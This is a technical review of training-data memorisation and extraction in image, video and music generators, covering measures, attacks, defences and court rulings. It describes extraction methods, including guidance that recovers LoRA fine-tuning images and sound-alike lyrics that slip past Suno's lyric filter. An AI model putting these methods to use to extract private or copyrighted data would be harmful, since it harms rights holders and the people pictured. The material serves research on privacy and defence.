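A fixed limit also fails when many training images resemble each other. The researchers found this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Even with a strict limit of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from the nearest training image but about as close to many others. A real copy was 0.07 from its original, while almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. For CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore compared each generated image's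 distance to the nearest training image with its average distance to the nearest 50.

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler rule of the same kind. An output counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The rule agrees well with human judgement, but it misses copies of a picture that appears twice in the training set, because the nearest and second nearest images are then equally far away.

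Many later studies use SSCD, a network that recognises copied images even when they have small changes. It converts each image into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 for identical images. There is no agreed threshold for counting an output as a copy. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) calls a match strict above 0.7 and loose above 0.6. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) uses 0.5 and describes it as the most rigorous threshold in earlier work. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counts a video frame as a copy above 0.4.

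Researchers must also decide whether copying part of a picture counts as memorisation. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorisation, which reproduces a whole training image, from local memorisation, where the copied part can be hidden in an otherwise new picture. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, describes "template verbatims", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but varies some parts. To confirm one, a researcher has to find the original and mask the parts that changed.

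The number of copies found can depend heavily on what counts as a copy. Webster's published list has 500 prompts that seemed to trigger copying. According to Kim and No, the list labels 345 of them as copies of some type, but only 86 as near-identical matches. They also found that some prompts produced a copy only with particular seeds, and that others produced a match to a different training image from the expected one. Most earlier studies had used all 500 prompts.

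### Extraction from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. They expected it to copy pictures that appeared many times in the training set, so they used CLIP to find near-duplicates. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each caption, or 175 million in total.

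To find likely copies, the researchers compared the outputs with each other. Different seeds normally give different pictures for the same prompt, so if at least 10 of the 500 pictures were nearly identical, the model was probably reproducing a stored image. Some of the groups this produced had little in common except a grey background, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two pictures by the pair of matching tiles that differed most. They then compared the most suspicious pictures with the training images.

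They found 94 images within the limit of 0.15. Inspecting the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye raised the total to 109. (The paper gives the number of additional copies as 13, which would make 107.) A total of 109 is about one copy for every 3,200 captions. The first 50 images in the ranking were all real copies. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person, and 35% had a copyright notice that explicitly restricted their use.

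Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. The researchers had deliberately searched among duplicated images, so this result alone can't show how likely a unique image is to be extracted. They also tried the images that were least like the rest of the training set. They extracted none of 10,000 such images from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. All three were unique in Imagen's training set.

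Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorises much more than Stable Diffusion. The comparison of duplicated images is uneven because the Stable Diffusion figure covers 350,000 images, many of them presumably less duplicated than the top 1,000. The test with unusual images is a fairer comparison and supports the same conclusion. Imagen was larger, and Google had trained it for longer on fewer images, so the result does not show which difference mattered most.

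All these figures depend on what the researchers knew in advance. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on help such as known captions, access to the training set or very large-scale filtering. Users of commercial products usually have neither the captions nor the training set. However, Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and the commercial Midjourney v4 with several orders of magnitude fewer calculations than earlier attacks.

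### Autoregressive and fine-tuned models

The standard extraction test for text can also be applied to autoregressive image models, using the first tokens of a training image instead of the opening of a passage. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) adapts methods from language models to three families of image generators with 208 million to 2.1 billion parameters. The models were trained on ImageNet-1k, a public collection of labelled photographs. The study used the whole training set to look for extracted images, and a separate set of photographs that were not in the training data to check for false alarms.

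The paper concludes that autoregressive models leak more than diffusion models. Part of that comparison rests on membership inference, which does not require the model to reproduce anything. The models tested generate images from a category label rather than a written prompt, and they are far simpler than a commercial system. The result does not measure leakage from native generators such as GPT-4o's, but it is a reason to test them.

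Fine-tuning creates a different risk. Users often take a public model, train it further on a few pictures of one person, object or style, and share the result online. Wu and colleagues asked whether someone who downloads both versions can recover these pictures. They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution of images, p, towards the distribution of the new pictures, q:

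p_tuned ∝ p^(1−λ) · q^λ

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and rises with more training. The attacker continues in the same direction. If ε_old and ε_new are the two models' estimates of the noise in a picture, the attacker removes noise according to

ε_new + (w − 1) · (ε_new − ε_old), with w = 1/λ

If fine-tuning has moved the model halfway, λ is 0.5 and w is 2, so the attacker adds the difference between the estimates once more, which pushes the outputs towards the new pictures. The attacker generates many images this way, groups similar ones and keeps the most central image in each group.

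In most cases Wu and colleagues recovered about 20% of the fine-tuning images. Their tests included models trained on ten paintings by a single artist, models of particular objects, and real models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They assumed by default that the attacker knew the training captions, although they could also recover some caption information from the weights. The recovery rate is far higher than for Stable Diffusion, but a fine-tuning set has only a handful of images and the attacker has the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

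### Why diffusion models copy, and why they usually do not

A diffusion model's training objective favours copying. Gu and colleagues show that the best possible solution for a finite training set can produce only copies of the images in it. Given a noisy image z, a perfect denoiser would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of all the training images xₙ, with weights proportional to

exp(−‖α · xₙ − z‖² ÷ 2σ²)

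where α is the share of the original signal that remains and σ is the amount of noise.

Suppose the training set has two single-pixel images, with values 0 and 1. The noisy pixel is 0.4, and α is 1. If σ is 1, the weights are about 52% and 48%, and the estimate is 0.48, a blend of both images. If σ is 0.1, the first image has more than 99.99% of the weight, and the estimate is practically 0. As the noise falls, the process settles on the nearest training image.

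Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that limits on network capacity and training time keep real models from reaching this solution. When they trained a standard model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of 10,000 outputs was a copy by their rule. With 5,000 images or fewer, copies became noticeable. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual amount of training, more than 90% of the outputs were copies.

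They then measured the largest training set at which at least 90% of outputs were copies. It was about 1,000 images when the images were 32 pixels wide and about 8,000 when they were 8 pixels wide, since smaller images contain less to store. Making the network two and a half times wider raised the figure for the 32-pixel images to about 5,000. Making it deeper raised the figure at first and then lowered it, so the number of parameters alone does not predict how much a model will copy.

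When Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 images, more than 65% of the outputs became copies of training images. A label that few images share may lead the model to reproduce them, because it has only those few to learn from for that label. Captions in a text-to-image system can be just as specific, and Kim and No cite earlier work by Somepalli and colleagues that identified specific captions as a major cause of memorisation.

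Gu and colleagues found no copies from the full CIFAR-10 set, which conflicts with the earlier study, in which Nasr and colleagues extracted 1,280 of the set's images, or 2.5%. Nasr and colleagues generated more than a million images with 16 models, so at least 0.12% of the outputs were copies. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 12 copies. Each of the 16 models had trained on only half the images, which makes copying more likely. The rule that Gu and colleagues used also cannot count copies of duplicated images, and CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates.

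### Duplicates, common parts and padding

Each repetition of an image in the training data gives the network another chance to fit it closely. Removing duplicates should therefore reduce copying, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on deduplicated data. Near-identical copies are much rarer in that model, but Webster found that template copies persist even in systems trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication that looks for near-identical images could easily miss two advertisements that share a layout but show different products.

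*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model also copies examples that are unique in its training data. The researchers trained diffusion models on artificial strings of symbols built by nested rules, much as a picture is made of objects, which are made of parts. Each training set contained 20,000 of more than six billion possible strings. Even when every string was unique, the models first copied the strings made of common parts. The researchers conclude that removing duplicates from training data does not provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

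Artificial data let them separate copying from chance. If 30% of all valid combinations of parts occur in the training set, even a model that samples fairly will reproduce training combinations 30% of the time. They therefore calculate

λ = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (1 − expected share)

This λ is unrelated to the one for fine-tuned models. If the observed share is 50%, λ is about 0.29. The same calculation would be hard to apply to a real photograph, which has no known list of valid alternatives.

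Most of the evidence comes from these strings, although Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues report the same effects in image models. The three unusual pictures extracted from Imagen do not contradict these effects, because that experiment did not compare unusual pictures with typical unique ones and so cannot show which type the model copied more readily.

Kim and No propose another cause, in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, CLIP, always produces 77 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token position. An end marker follows the user's words, and if the prompt is short, the software repeats this marker to fill the remaining positions. CLIP's training optimises only the end marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. The image network receives all 77 vectors, so a short prompt gives it many near-copies of this summary. Every known memorised prompt had fewer than 40 tokens,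 which left more than 30 positions for repeated markers.

To test the idea, they took 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training image and replaced some of the vectors with zeros. They then measured how similar the new output was to the original one:

| Vectors set to zero | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The end marker alone | 0.95 |
| The user's words | 0.42 |
| The padding | 0.07 |
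| The end marker and the padding | 0.04 |

Removing the padding had a far greater effect than removing the user's words. This comparison is not conclusive, because an image network that loses most of its input may produce a bad picture, which would also have a low similarity score. Kim and No got more convincing evidence from a gentler change, replacing the padding with exclamation marks. The similarity fell to 0.14, while the scores for image quality and agreement with the prompt stayed close to their usual level.

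Kim and No then use the result to explain why Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes far fewer exact copies than version 1.4. They argue that the major reason was a new text encoder, which no longer uses the end marker as padding, whereas other researchers credited the deduplicated training data. Kim and No also cite earlier work as evidence that deduplication alone cannot eliminate memorisation.

The newer version differs in both its data and its encoder, so the evidence does not establish which change mattered more. Training version 1.4 on deduplicated data with the old padding, or on the original data with neutral padding, could separate the two effects. The padding experiments changed a model that was already trained, so they show how version 1.4 recalls a stored image but not why it stored that image. Padding alone cannot explain which images the model memorised, because every short prompt has repeated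 end markers and most do not produce a copy. Duplication and specific captions explain this better. Both accounts can be true if duplication helps the model store an image and padding makes the image easier to recall.

### Copied content and copied motion in video

A generated video can copy a person's appearance, movement or both. The way someone walks, for example, can identify them, so movement may be private even if the face is new. Chen and colleagues therefore measure content and motion separately.

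For content, they compare every frame of the generated clip with every frame of a training clip and keep the highest SSCD score, so one copied frame is enough to produce a high score. An earlier method combined the scores of all frames and could miss a clip in which only a few frames were copies.

For motion, they calculate the optical flow, which gives the direction and speed of each point in the picture from one frame to the next. They compare the flow in the two clips and look for the three consecutive frame transitions that agree best:

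motion score = max over i, j of (Sᵢ,ⱼ + Sᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ + Sᵢ₊₂,ⱼ₊₂) ÷ 3

Here Sᵢ,ⱼ is the similarity between the movement after frame i of the generated clip and the movement after frame j of the training clip. A slow camera pan looks much the same in any video, so the method discards movement in which almost all points go in one direction. It also discards frames in which almost nothing moves.

People labelled 1,000 generated clips to check these measures. The reported F1 scores combine false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1. The content measure scored 0.919, compared with 0.814 for the earlier method. The motion measure scored 0.870, but only 0.633 without the step that discards ordinary camera movement.

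They then generated videos from 500 captions belonging to the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a large public collection. They also tested ModelScope, a model built on Stable Diffusion, for copies of still images, and RaMViD, which takes no prompts. The table gives the share of generated clips that passed the thresholds, 0.4 for content and 0.5 for motion:

| Video model | Training data tested | Copied content | Copied motion |
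|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | WebVid-10M | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| ModelScope | LAION (still images) | 15.40% | – |
| LaVie | WebVid-10M | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | WebVid-10M | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | WebVid-10M | 3.93% | 22.68% |
| RaMViD | UCF-101 | 45.00% | 23.75% |

The researchers chose captions that were likely to cause copying, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also used a lower content threshold than most of the image studies above. But LaVie and both VideoCrafter models had also trained on private collections that outsiders could not search, so the true amount of copying may be higher.

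The LAION result shows that still images are at risk as well as footage. Developers often make a video model by training an image model on video, and earlier work had suggested that this reduces copying. Chen and colleagues found that such a model can nevertheless reproduce still images from the first stage of training. A photographer's picture could therefore appear in a generated video even if it was never in a video training set.

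The VideoCrafter models copied content much less often than ModelScope, but the difference in motion was smaller. Either these models store movement more readily than appearance, or the motion measure counts some common real-life movements, such as a flag waving, as copied. *VidLeaks* (2026) supports the second explanation, calling optical flow unreliable for this purpose because text-to-video models learn the general texture of a movement, with random variation, rather than its exact path. To help test whether a video was in the training data, the paper instead measures how consistently a scene develops across repeated generations from the same caption.

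*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes how such copies form as a video model, CogVideoX-2b, learns single clips, including one of an octopus and one of a spinning top. At first the outputs were unrelated to the clip. Later the scene and its typical movement stayed the same across seeds, but the shape of the octopus's body still varied. In the end, every seed produced the training clip. In these examples the model learned the movement before the exact appearance, so an output can share the motion of its source without containing a copied frame. The examples are few, however, and training on one clip is an extreme case.

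### Watermarks, subtitles and familiar programmes

A generator can also reveal its training data without copying a whole picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew distorted watermarks of Getty Images and its iStock service. A stock agency puts the same mark on a huge number of photographs, so the mark is heavily duplicated even if every photograph is unique, and removing duplicate photographs would leave it in place. This fits well with the finding that models first copy examples made of common parts.

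A watermark in a generated image is good evidence that the training data contained watermarked pictures, but it doesn't identify any of them. The rest of the image may be new. If the model has learned that news or sports photographs often carry a watermark, it can add one to an image that resembles nothing in the agency's collection.

This distinction mattered in Getty's London lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claims about training and about copied outputs. In November 2025 the High Court found that watermarks produced by early versions had infringed Getty's trade marks, but only to a very limited extent. It rejected the remaining copyright claim, that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The court did not have to decide how to treat a model from which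 someone had extracted a particular photograph. Nasr and colleagues raise the same unresolved question, noting that lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a network that can reproduce an image "contains" it.

Subtitles are a similar trace. After Google released Veo 3 in 2025, users complained that it put garbled subtitles on clips with speech, even when they had asked for none. This probably happened because many of the training videos had subtitles as part of the picture. Veo's prompt rewriter can also add a transcription to a request, so the words may sometimes have come from there. The garbled letters suggest that the video network had learned what subtitles look like and where they belong, but had no clear text to draw.

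Journalists who tested OpenAI's Sora also obtained clips that closely resembled well-known games and television programmes. This is weaker evidence of copying than a matching frame, because a model could learn the look of a series from trailers, fan videos or still pictures, and because people easily notice a resemblance when they have asked for one. A frame-by-frame comparison with the original programme, like the one for WebVid-10M, would show whether Sora had reproduced footage or only its style.

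### What reduces copying, and at what cost

Removing duplicates before training is still worthwhile, but it can't fix a finished model, and training a new one is expensive. Many recent methods therefore change how an existing model generates a picture. One of the simplest, by Kim and No, replaces the padding in short prompts. When they also set the end marker to zero, the similarity to the original copied output fell to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the quality score changed only from 5.47 to 5.42, and the time per image was nearly the same. The fix works only on models that pad short prompts with end markers, so it does not help with newer designs that have dropped this practice.

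Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, aim for a method that also works on template copies. Their system, GUARD, makes three estimates of the noise at each step: ε₀ without any text, ε₁ with the user's prompt, and ε₂ with the same prompt after it has reduced the network's attention to a few tokens. It selects tokens whose attention is more than about three standard deviations above the average, because these seem to trigger the copy. It then combines the estimates as

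ε₀ + s · (ε₂ − ε₀) − r · (ε₁ − ε₀)

The second term moves the picture towards the altered prompt, and the third moves it away from the result the original prompt would have given. The numbers s and r set the strength of each. The system calculates all three estimates together, so this adds little time.

The table shows the average similarity to the training image, followed by a score for how well the picture matches the prompt. The middle row gives the earlier method with the lowest similarity in each case:

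| | Stable Diffusion 1.4, near-identical copies | Stable Diffusion 1.4, template copies | Stable Diffusion 2.0, template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.875 / 0.346 | 0.776 / 0.219 | 0.735 / 0.215 |
| Best earlier method | 0.113 / 0.258 | 0.479 / 0.188 | 0.260 / 0.183 |
| GUARD | 0.079 / 0.266 | 0.517 / 0.186 | 0.193 / 0.183 |

GUARD almost eliminated near-identical copies, but template copies in version 1.4 remained above 0.5, and an earlier method did slightly better on them. GUARD also weakened the match between images and prompts. For near-identical copies, the prompt-match score fell by 23%, but this overstates the loss because a copied picture naturally fits the caption it was stored with. Compared with the model's score of 0.299 on a sample of its training data, the drop is 11%.

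Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Kim and No found that an earlier defence by Wen and colleagues left a similarity of 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.115 for the same defence and model. The two tests used different prompts, and Zhao and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest similarity within a limit on lost quality. They compared outputs with the training image, whereas Kim and No compared them with the model's own unprotected output. Zhao and colleagues also kept only prompts with a similarity above 0.7 without the defence. If a test includes many prompts that cause little copying even without a defence, the average with the defence looks better than it should.

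Averages can also hide damage to individual pictures. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) shows examples in which some existing defences added irrelevant objects and others visibly reduced image quality. The paper proposes a competing defence, and its examples favour that method, but they illustrate failures that a single score for how well images match their prompts might not detect.

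None of these methods removes the image from the weights. An operator who runs the model on its own servers can enforce them, but someone who downloads the model can switch them off. This matters most for LoRAs, small add-on files that fine-tune a public model, which users share in large numbers. A website that hosts LoRAs usually has neither the training pictures nor any control over how people use the files.

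*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) filters the LoRA itself. The method uses singular value decomposition to split the LoRA's changes to the model into separate directions, then measures how closely each one aligns with the main directions in the original model. Directions that align closely tend to hold the general style, while the others tend to hold details of particular training pictures. The filter weakens or removes the less aligned directions and needs no training images.

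With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the softer version of the filter reduced similarity to training images from 0.76 to 0.57 for a LoRA trained on Pokémon pictures, and from 0.93 to 0.52 for one trained on celebrity faces. Image quality and prompt match scores improved slightly. With SDXL, a newer base model, the filter reduced similarity for faces only from 0.84 to 0.68, while deduplication before training reduced it to 0.56. All of these values are above 0.5, the threshold Kim and No use, so the filter makes copies less exact but does not reliably prevent them.

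An operator can also stop a generation that looks like a copy, without changing the model. Chen and colleagues detect likely copies in video by comparing the model's noise estimates with and without the prompt. Memorised prompts usually produce a larger difference than others, because they steer every seed towards the same result. After one step, which took 0.7 seconds, a copied clip had a higher warning score than an original one 89% of the time for content and 81% for motion. Using all 50 steps raised these figures to 98% and 93%, but took 35 seconds, by which time the model had already generated the clip.

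## Songs, voices and identities recalled across modalities

A generated song can copy an existing one in several independent ways. It may use the same melody with a different singer, or the same singer's voice with a new tune. A model can store a song's melody, harmony (the chords), rhythm, lyrics and timbre, the quality that makes two people singing the same note sound different. It could also reproduce a particular recording, with all these parts together.

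In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which a model reproduced a song's melody more consistently than its singer's voice. They gave YuE, an open model that turns lyrics into songs, the words of a Mandarin ballad by Rene Liu, once without a style description and three times with different ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the melody's similarity to the original stayed between 0.90 and 0.95, while the voice's similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. For this song at least, the melody seems to have depended on the lyrics, and the voice more on the requested style.

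No single measure covers all the parts of a song. Audio fingerprinting, the technique behind Shazam, recognises a particular recording, so it can miss a new performance of the same song. Software for detecting cover versions is meant to catch such performances. Roh and colleagues use one such measure, CoverID. Its results are hard to interpret because they describe it as a measure of overlap with the training data but mark lower values as better in their tables.

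Their main scores come from AudioJudge, a method in which a version of GPT-4o compares two recordings and rates how similar they are in melody, rhythm, harmony, vocal identity and style. The recordings include the sung words, so similar lyrics could raise the scores for the music.

### Copies and hidden marks in open music models

MusicGen, an open music model from Meta, sometimes reproduces exact or nearly exact fragments of its training music when a user prompts it with a training sample. Its developers reported this, and YuE's developers also checked their model's output for copies. Both teams could compare the output with the training data, which musicians who suspect a company of using their work usually do not have.

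In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a method for people without that access. A musician hides a mark in a recording before publishing it, then looks for the mark in a model's output. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small MusicGen model on about 5,400 ten-second clips, minus those they held back for testing. For one copy, half of the training clips contained a mark. Both models then continued 200 clips that neither had seen in training, and the researchers tested whether a detector could tell their outputs apart.

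The detection score in the table is the chance that a random output from the marked model looks more marked than a random output from the clean one. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than random guessing. Sound quality is an automatic estimate for the marked training clips, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Mark in the training music | Detection score | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|
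| Audible tone at 440 hertz | 0.78 | 2.12 |
| Tone at 10 hertz, too low to hear | 0.71 | 4.59 |
| AudioSeal, a standard inaudible watermark | 0.49 | 4.39 |
| AudioSeal applied 10 times | 0.51 | 3.51 |
| AudioSeal applied 50 times | 0.71 | 1.86 |

AudioSeal probably failed because MusicGen's audio encoder removed most of the watermark before the model could learn it. When Epple and colleagues passed watermarked clips through the encoder alone, AudioSeal's detector was right only 57% of the time. Applying the watermark 50 times raised this to 89% but badly damaged the music. The 10-hertz tone survived better, although anyone preparing training data could remove it with a simple filter.

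Training strengthened the models' tendency to continue a mark already present in the clip they were given, but the experiment did not test whether a model would produce the mark unprompted. Even the clean model sometimes continued an audible tone. Roh and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that inaudible watermarks "reliably resurface" in a model's output, which is a stronger claim than it supports. The effect was specific to the mark, since a model trained with the 440-hertz tone was no better than the clean one at continuing a tone at 880 hertz, with a score of 0.51.

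The small training set also makes the result hard to apply to commercial models. Half of the clips in the main experiment were marked, and the models were trained on them at the end of training. When only 10% of the clips contained the 440-hertz tone, the score fell to 0.68. One musician's work would normally be a far smaller share of a commercial training set. *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) applies the same idea to models trained only on audio, with echoes as the mark.

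### Songs recalled from sound-alike lyrics

Suno, a commercial song generator, rejects requests that contain copyrighted English lyrics it recognises. Roh and colleagues tested whether it would reproduce a song from lyrics that sound like the original but have a different meaning. The title of their paper comes from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", where "mom's spaghetti" became "Bob's confetti". They compared these lyrics with paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed the sound, and with random words. AudioJudge gave the following scores for similarity to the original songs:

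| Lyrics given to Suno | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The paper reports the averages as 91%, 42.2% and 13.7%, but the 91% does not describe all the songs tested. The paper also lists results for 11 songs, with three versions of each, which average about 0.76 on the same three measures. The four Korean pop songs average 0.90 and the four English-language pop songs 0.58. "Let It Be" and "Espresso" score about 0.46 each, close to the average for paraphrases.

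The comparison groups were also small, with eight paraphrases of four songs and six sets of random words for only two songs, "Lose Yourself" and Kendrick Lamar's "DNA". A fairer comparison with random words limits the sound-alike results to the same two songs in the same proportions. This gives an average of about 0.71, still far above the 0.14 for random words, so Suno did not produce these similarities for just any lyrics.

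It is less clear that the sound of the words caused the recall. The paraphrases sounded different, but their melody score was 0.60, higher than the scores for the sound-alike versions of "Let It Be" (0.45) and "Espresso" (0.43). The paraphrases' low average is largely due to rhythm, which partly follows from the lyrics. Words with the same number of syllables and the same stresses tend to fit the same rhythm, even in a model that was not trained on the song.

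Many of the sound-alike lyrics also stayed close to the originals in wording. In a small sample, the overlap in vocabulary was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found only a weak correlation, between 0.24 and 0.40, between the lyrics' phonetic similarity to the originals and the musical scores, and it could be due to chance. They also measured similarity in meaning, which has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average musical score, calculated from their figures for the 11 songs. That is too few songs to show that meaning matters more than sound, but the result does not support the claim that sound alone is the cue.

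Roh and colleagues offer a second argument, based on how YuE represents text as numbers. The altered lyrics had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals in YuE's representation, but only 0.71 in a separate model trained to compare meanings. They conclude that YuE represents sound more than meaning. But the two scales are not directly comparable, and the YuE figures come from the model's input layer, averaged over the whole text, so shared words alone would raise the similarity. Measuring the similarity between unrelated songs in the same representation would show how unusual 0.90 is.

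There is better evidence for recall from exact lyrics. Fifteen people, told to ignore the words, compared songs generated by YuE with the originals. On a five-point scale, their median rating with the original lyrics was about 2.9 for English songs and 3.7 for Mandarin ones, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 with paraphrases. They did not rate the sound-alike songs, so the claim about those still depends mainly on AudioJudge. When AudioJudge was checked, songs scored between 65 and 92 out of 100 against their own originals and between 12 and 30 against other songs. AudioJudge can therefore tell songs apart, but the check doesn't show whether it was comparing the music or the words. Researchers could find out by setting the sound-alike lyrics to a new tune and scoring the result.

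The results nevertheless show a weakness in filters that compare the user's text with known lyrics. Roh and colleagues tried to detect altered lyrics by looking for text that sounded like a protected song but had a different meaning. This failed because the altered lyrics stayed too similar to the originals, but the test had only three examples of each type. They suggest also checking the generated audio against a database of protected works. The check would need to recognise melodies, because a filter that looks only for known recordings could miss a new performance.

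### The court's evidence in GEMA v Suno

Unlike Roh and colleagues, a German court that examined what Suno had memorized knew that the songs were in the training data. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued over six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), Suno had copied the music from YouTube and linked each recording with information such as its title, genre and lyrics. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of the generator.

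GEMA's employees and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but did not specify a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The dispute was about the music, so the lyrics in the outputs did not count as evidence. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), a law firm's summary, the judges listened to the songs themselves and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They accepted small differences from the originals. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty* reports that, in their view, replacing a major sixth with a minor sixth, a change of one semitone, did not break the connection to the original.

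GEMA entered the same request repeatedly for each song, from four times for "Mambo No. 5" to 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno produces two recordings per request, so 176 requests would normally give 352 recordings. GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly, so these figures can't be used to work out how often an ordinary user would get a copy. The judgment gives 176 only as the total number of requests for "Atemlos", although some accounts describe it as the number of attempts needed to get the copy. GEMA argued that other outputs also infringed its rights.

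Coincidence is a poor explanation for the match, even when the best output is selected from 352 recordings. A few notes could match by chance in that many recordings, but a recognisable melody with its harmony and rhythm is much less likely to, especially when the model has trained on the song and the request gives its title and full lyrics. The court concluded that the model contained the works in reproducible form.

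Suno's system uses both a transformer and a diffusion model, and each of its audio tokens represents about 10 to 50 milliseconds of sound with some detail removed. The court did not consider this loss decisive, comparing the model to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard information but still contain a copy. The comparison is limited because an MP3 plays back the same song every time, whereas Suno's output varies between requests.

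The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in Getty's case against Stability AI, but it did not have to rule on copied outputs, whereas the Munich judges could hear recognisable versions of the songs. Neither ruling settles whether other models memorise their training data. According to PPC Land, the Munich judges acknowledged that "Not all models memorize their training data."

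GEMA won most of its case against Suno on July 31, 2026. The court prohibited Suno from copying the six works in training, storing them in its models or offering those models in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also found Suno liable for damages for three of the songs and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5", but did not set an amount. The court rejected one claim because a song might take up to 176 requests. Under the relevant German law, a work is "made available" only if people can access it at a time of their choosing, and the court was not satisfied that they could.

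The judgment is not final, and Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno intends to appeal. Suno told Music Business Worldwide (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*) that the ruling misrepresented how its technology works, and that it had trained its models to create new songs. Suno has since introduced its v6 models, which are based on licences with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, according to ERR's *Tehismuusikarobot Suno sai plaadifirmad enda seljataha*. A licence makes it lawful to use the licensed music but does not prevent a model from memorising it.

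### Music videos recalled from lyrics

Roh and colleagues also gave the sound-alike lyrics to Google's Veo 3, with no visual description. They report that Veo 3 responded to the altered words of "Lose Yourself" by recreating typical elements of the original music video, including its setting, clothing and performer. The exact lyrics produced an even closer match: a male rapper in a hoodie in a dimly lit city, with a voice and rhythm that also resembled the song.

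This would be cross-modal leakage of training data if Veo 3 had stored the music video and reproduced it from text. But a hoodie and a dark street would suit many rap videos, so the model may have classified the text as rap and generated a typical scene. The evidence is example clips and descriptions, with no count of how often particular details appeared.

A prompt rewriter could also explain the result. Veo's rewriter is a language model, and language models can often recognise a famous song from altered lyrics. The version of "Lose Yourself" in the paper still contains the name "Rabbit", which belongs to Eminem's character in the film *8 Mile*. The rewriter could have identified the song and described a rapper in a hoodie, and the video model would then have followed that description. In that case, the system would have recalled a fact about the song from text, without needing stored footage.

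A comparison with newly written rap lyrics would test the stereotype explanation. If 18 of 20 clips made from the altered lyrics show a hoodie, but so do 16 of 20 made from new lyrics, the hoodie is weak evidence that the model learned it from the video. Details that neither the words nor the genre would suggest, such as an unusual object or a particular sequence of shots, would be more informative. If these recurred across seeds but did not appear with new lyrics, the model would probably have learned them from the video. Comparing frames and movement with the original, as Chen and colleagues did for other video models, could then show whether it had copied footage. Repeating the test without the rewriter, or reading the rewritten prompt, would show whether the rewriter or the video model recognised the song.

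The results for sound are somewhat stronger, because a melody is much more specific than a dark street. Veo 3 consistently produced the melody and rhythm of "Jingle Bells" from the song's lyrics. But the song has been recorded many times, so a model could learn the tune without storing any one recording.

### Stray phrases and borrowed voices

Text generated from audio can also contain training data. Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes writes words that nobody spoke. Users have found phrases such as "Thanks for watching" and subtitle credits in its transcripts of silence or noise. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. Captions often contain such phrases at the end of a video, where there may be only music or silence, so the model probably learned to associate them with the absence of speech.

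*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts it examined. This figure covers all invented text, much of which may not come from the training data in any recognisable form. A stock phrase such as "Thanks for watching" suggests that the training data included online videos but does not identify any of them, just as a Getty watermark in a generated picture does not identify a particular photograph.

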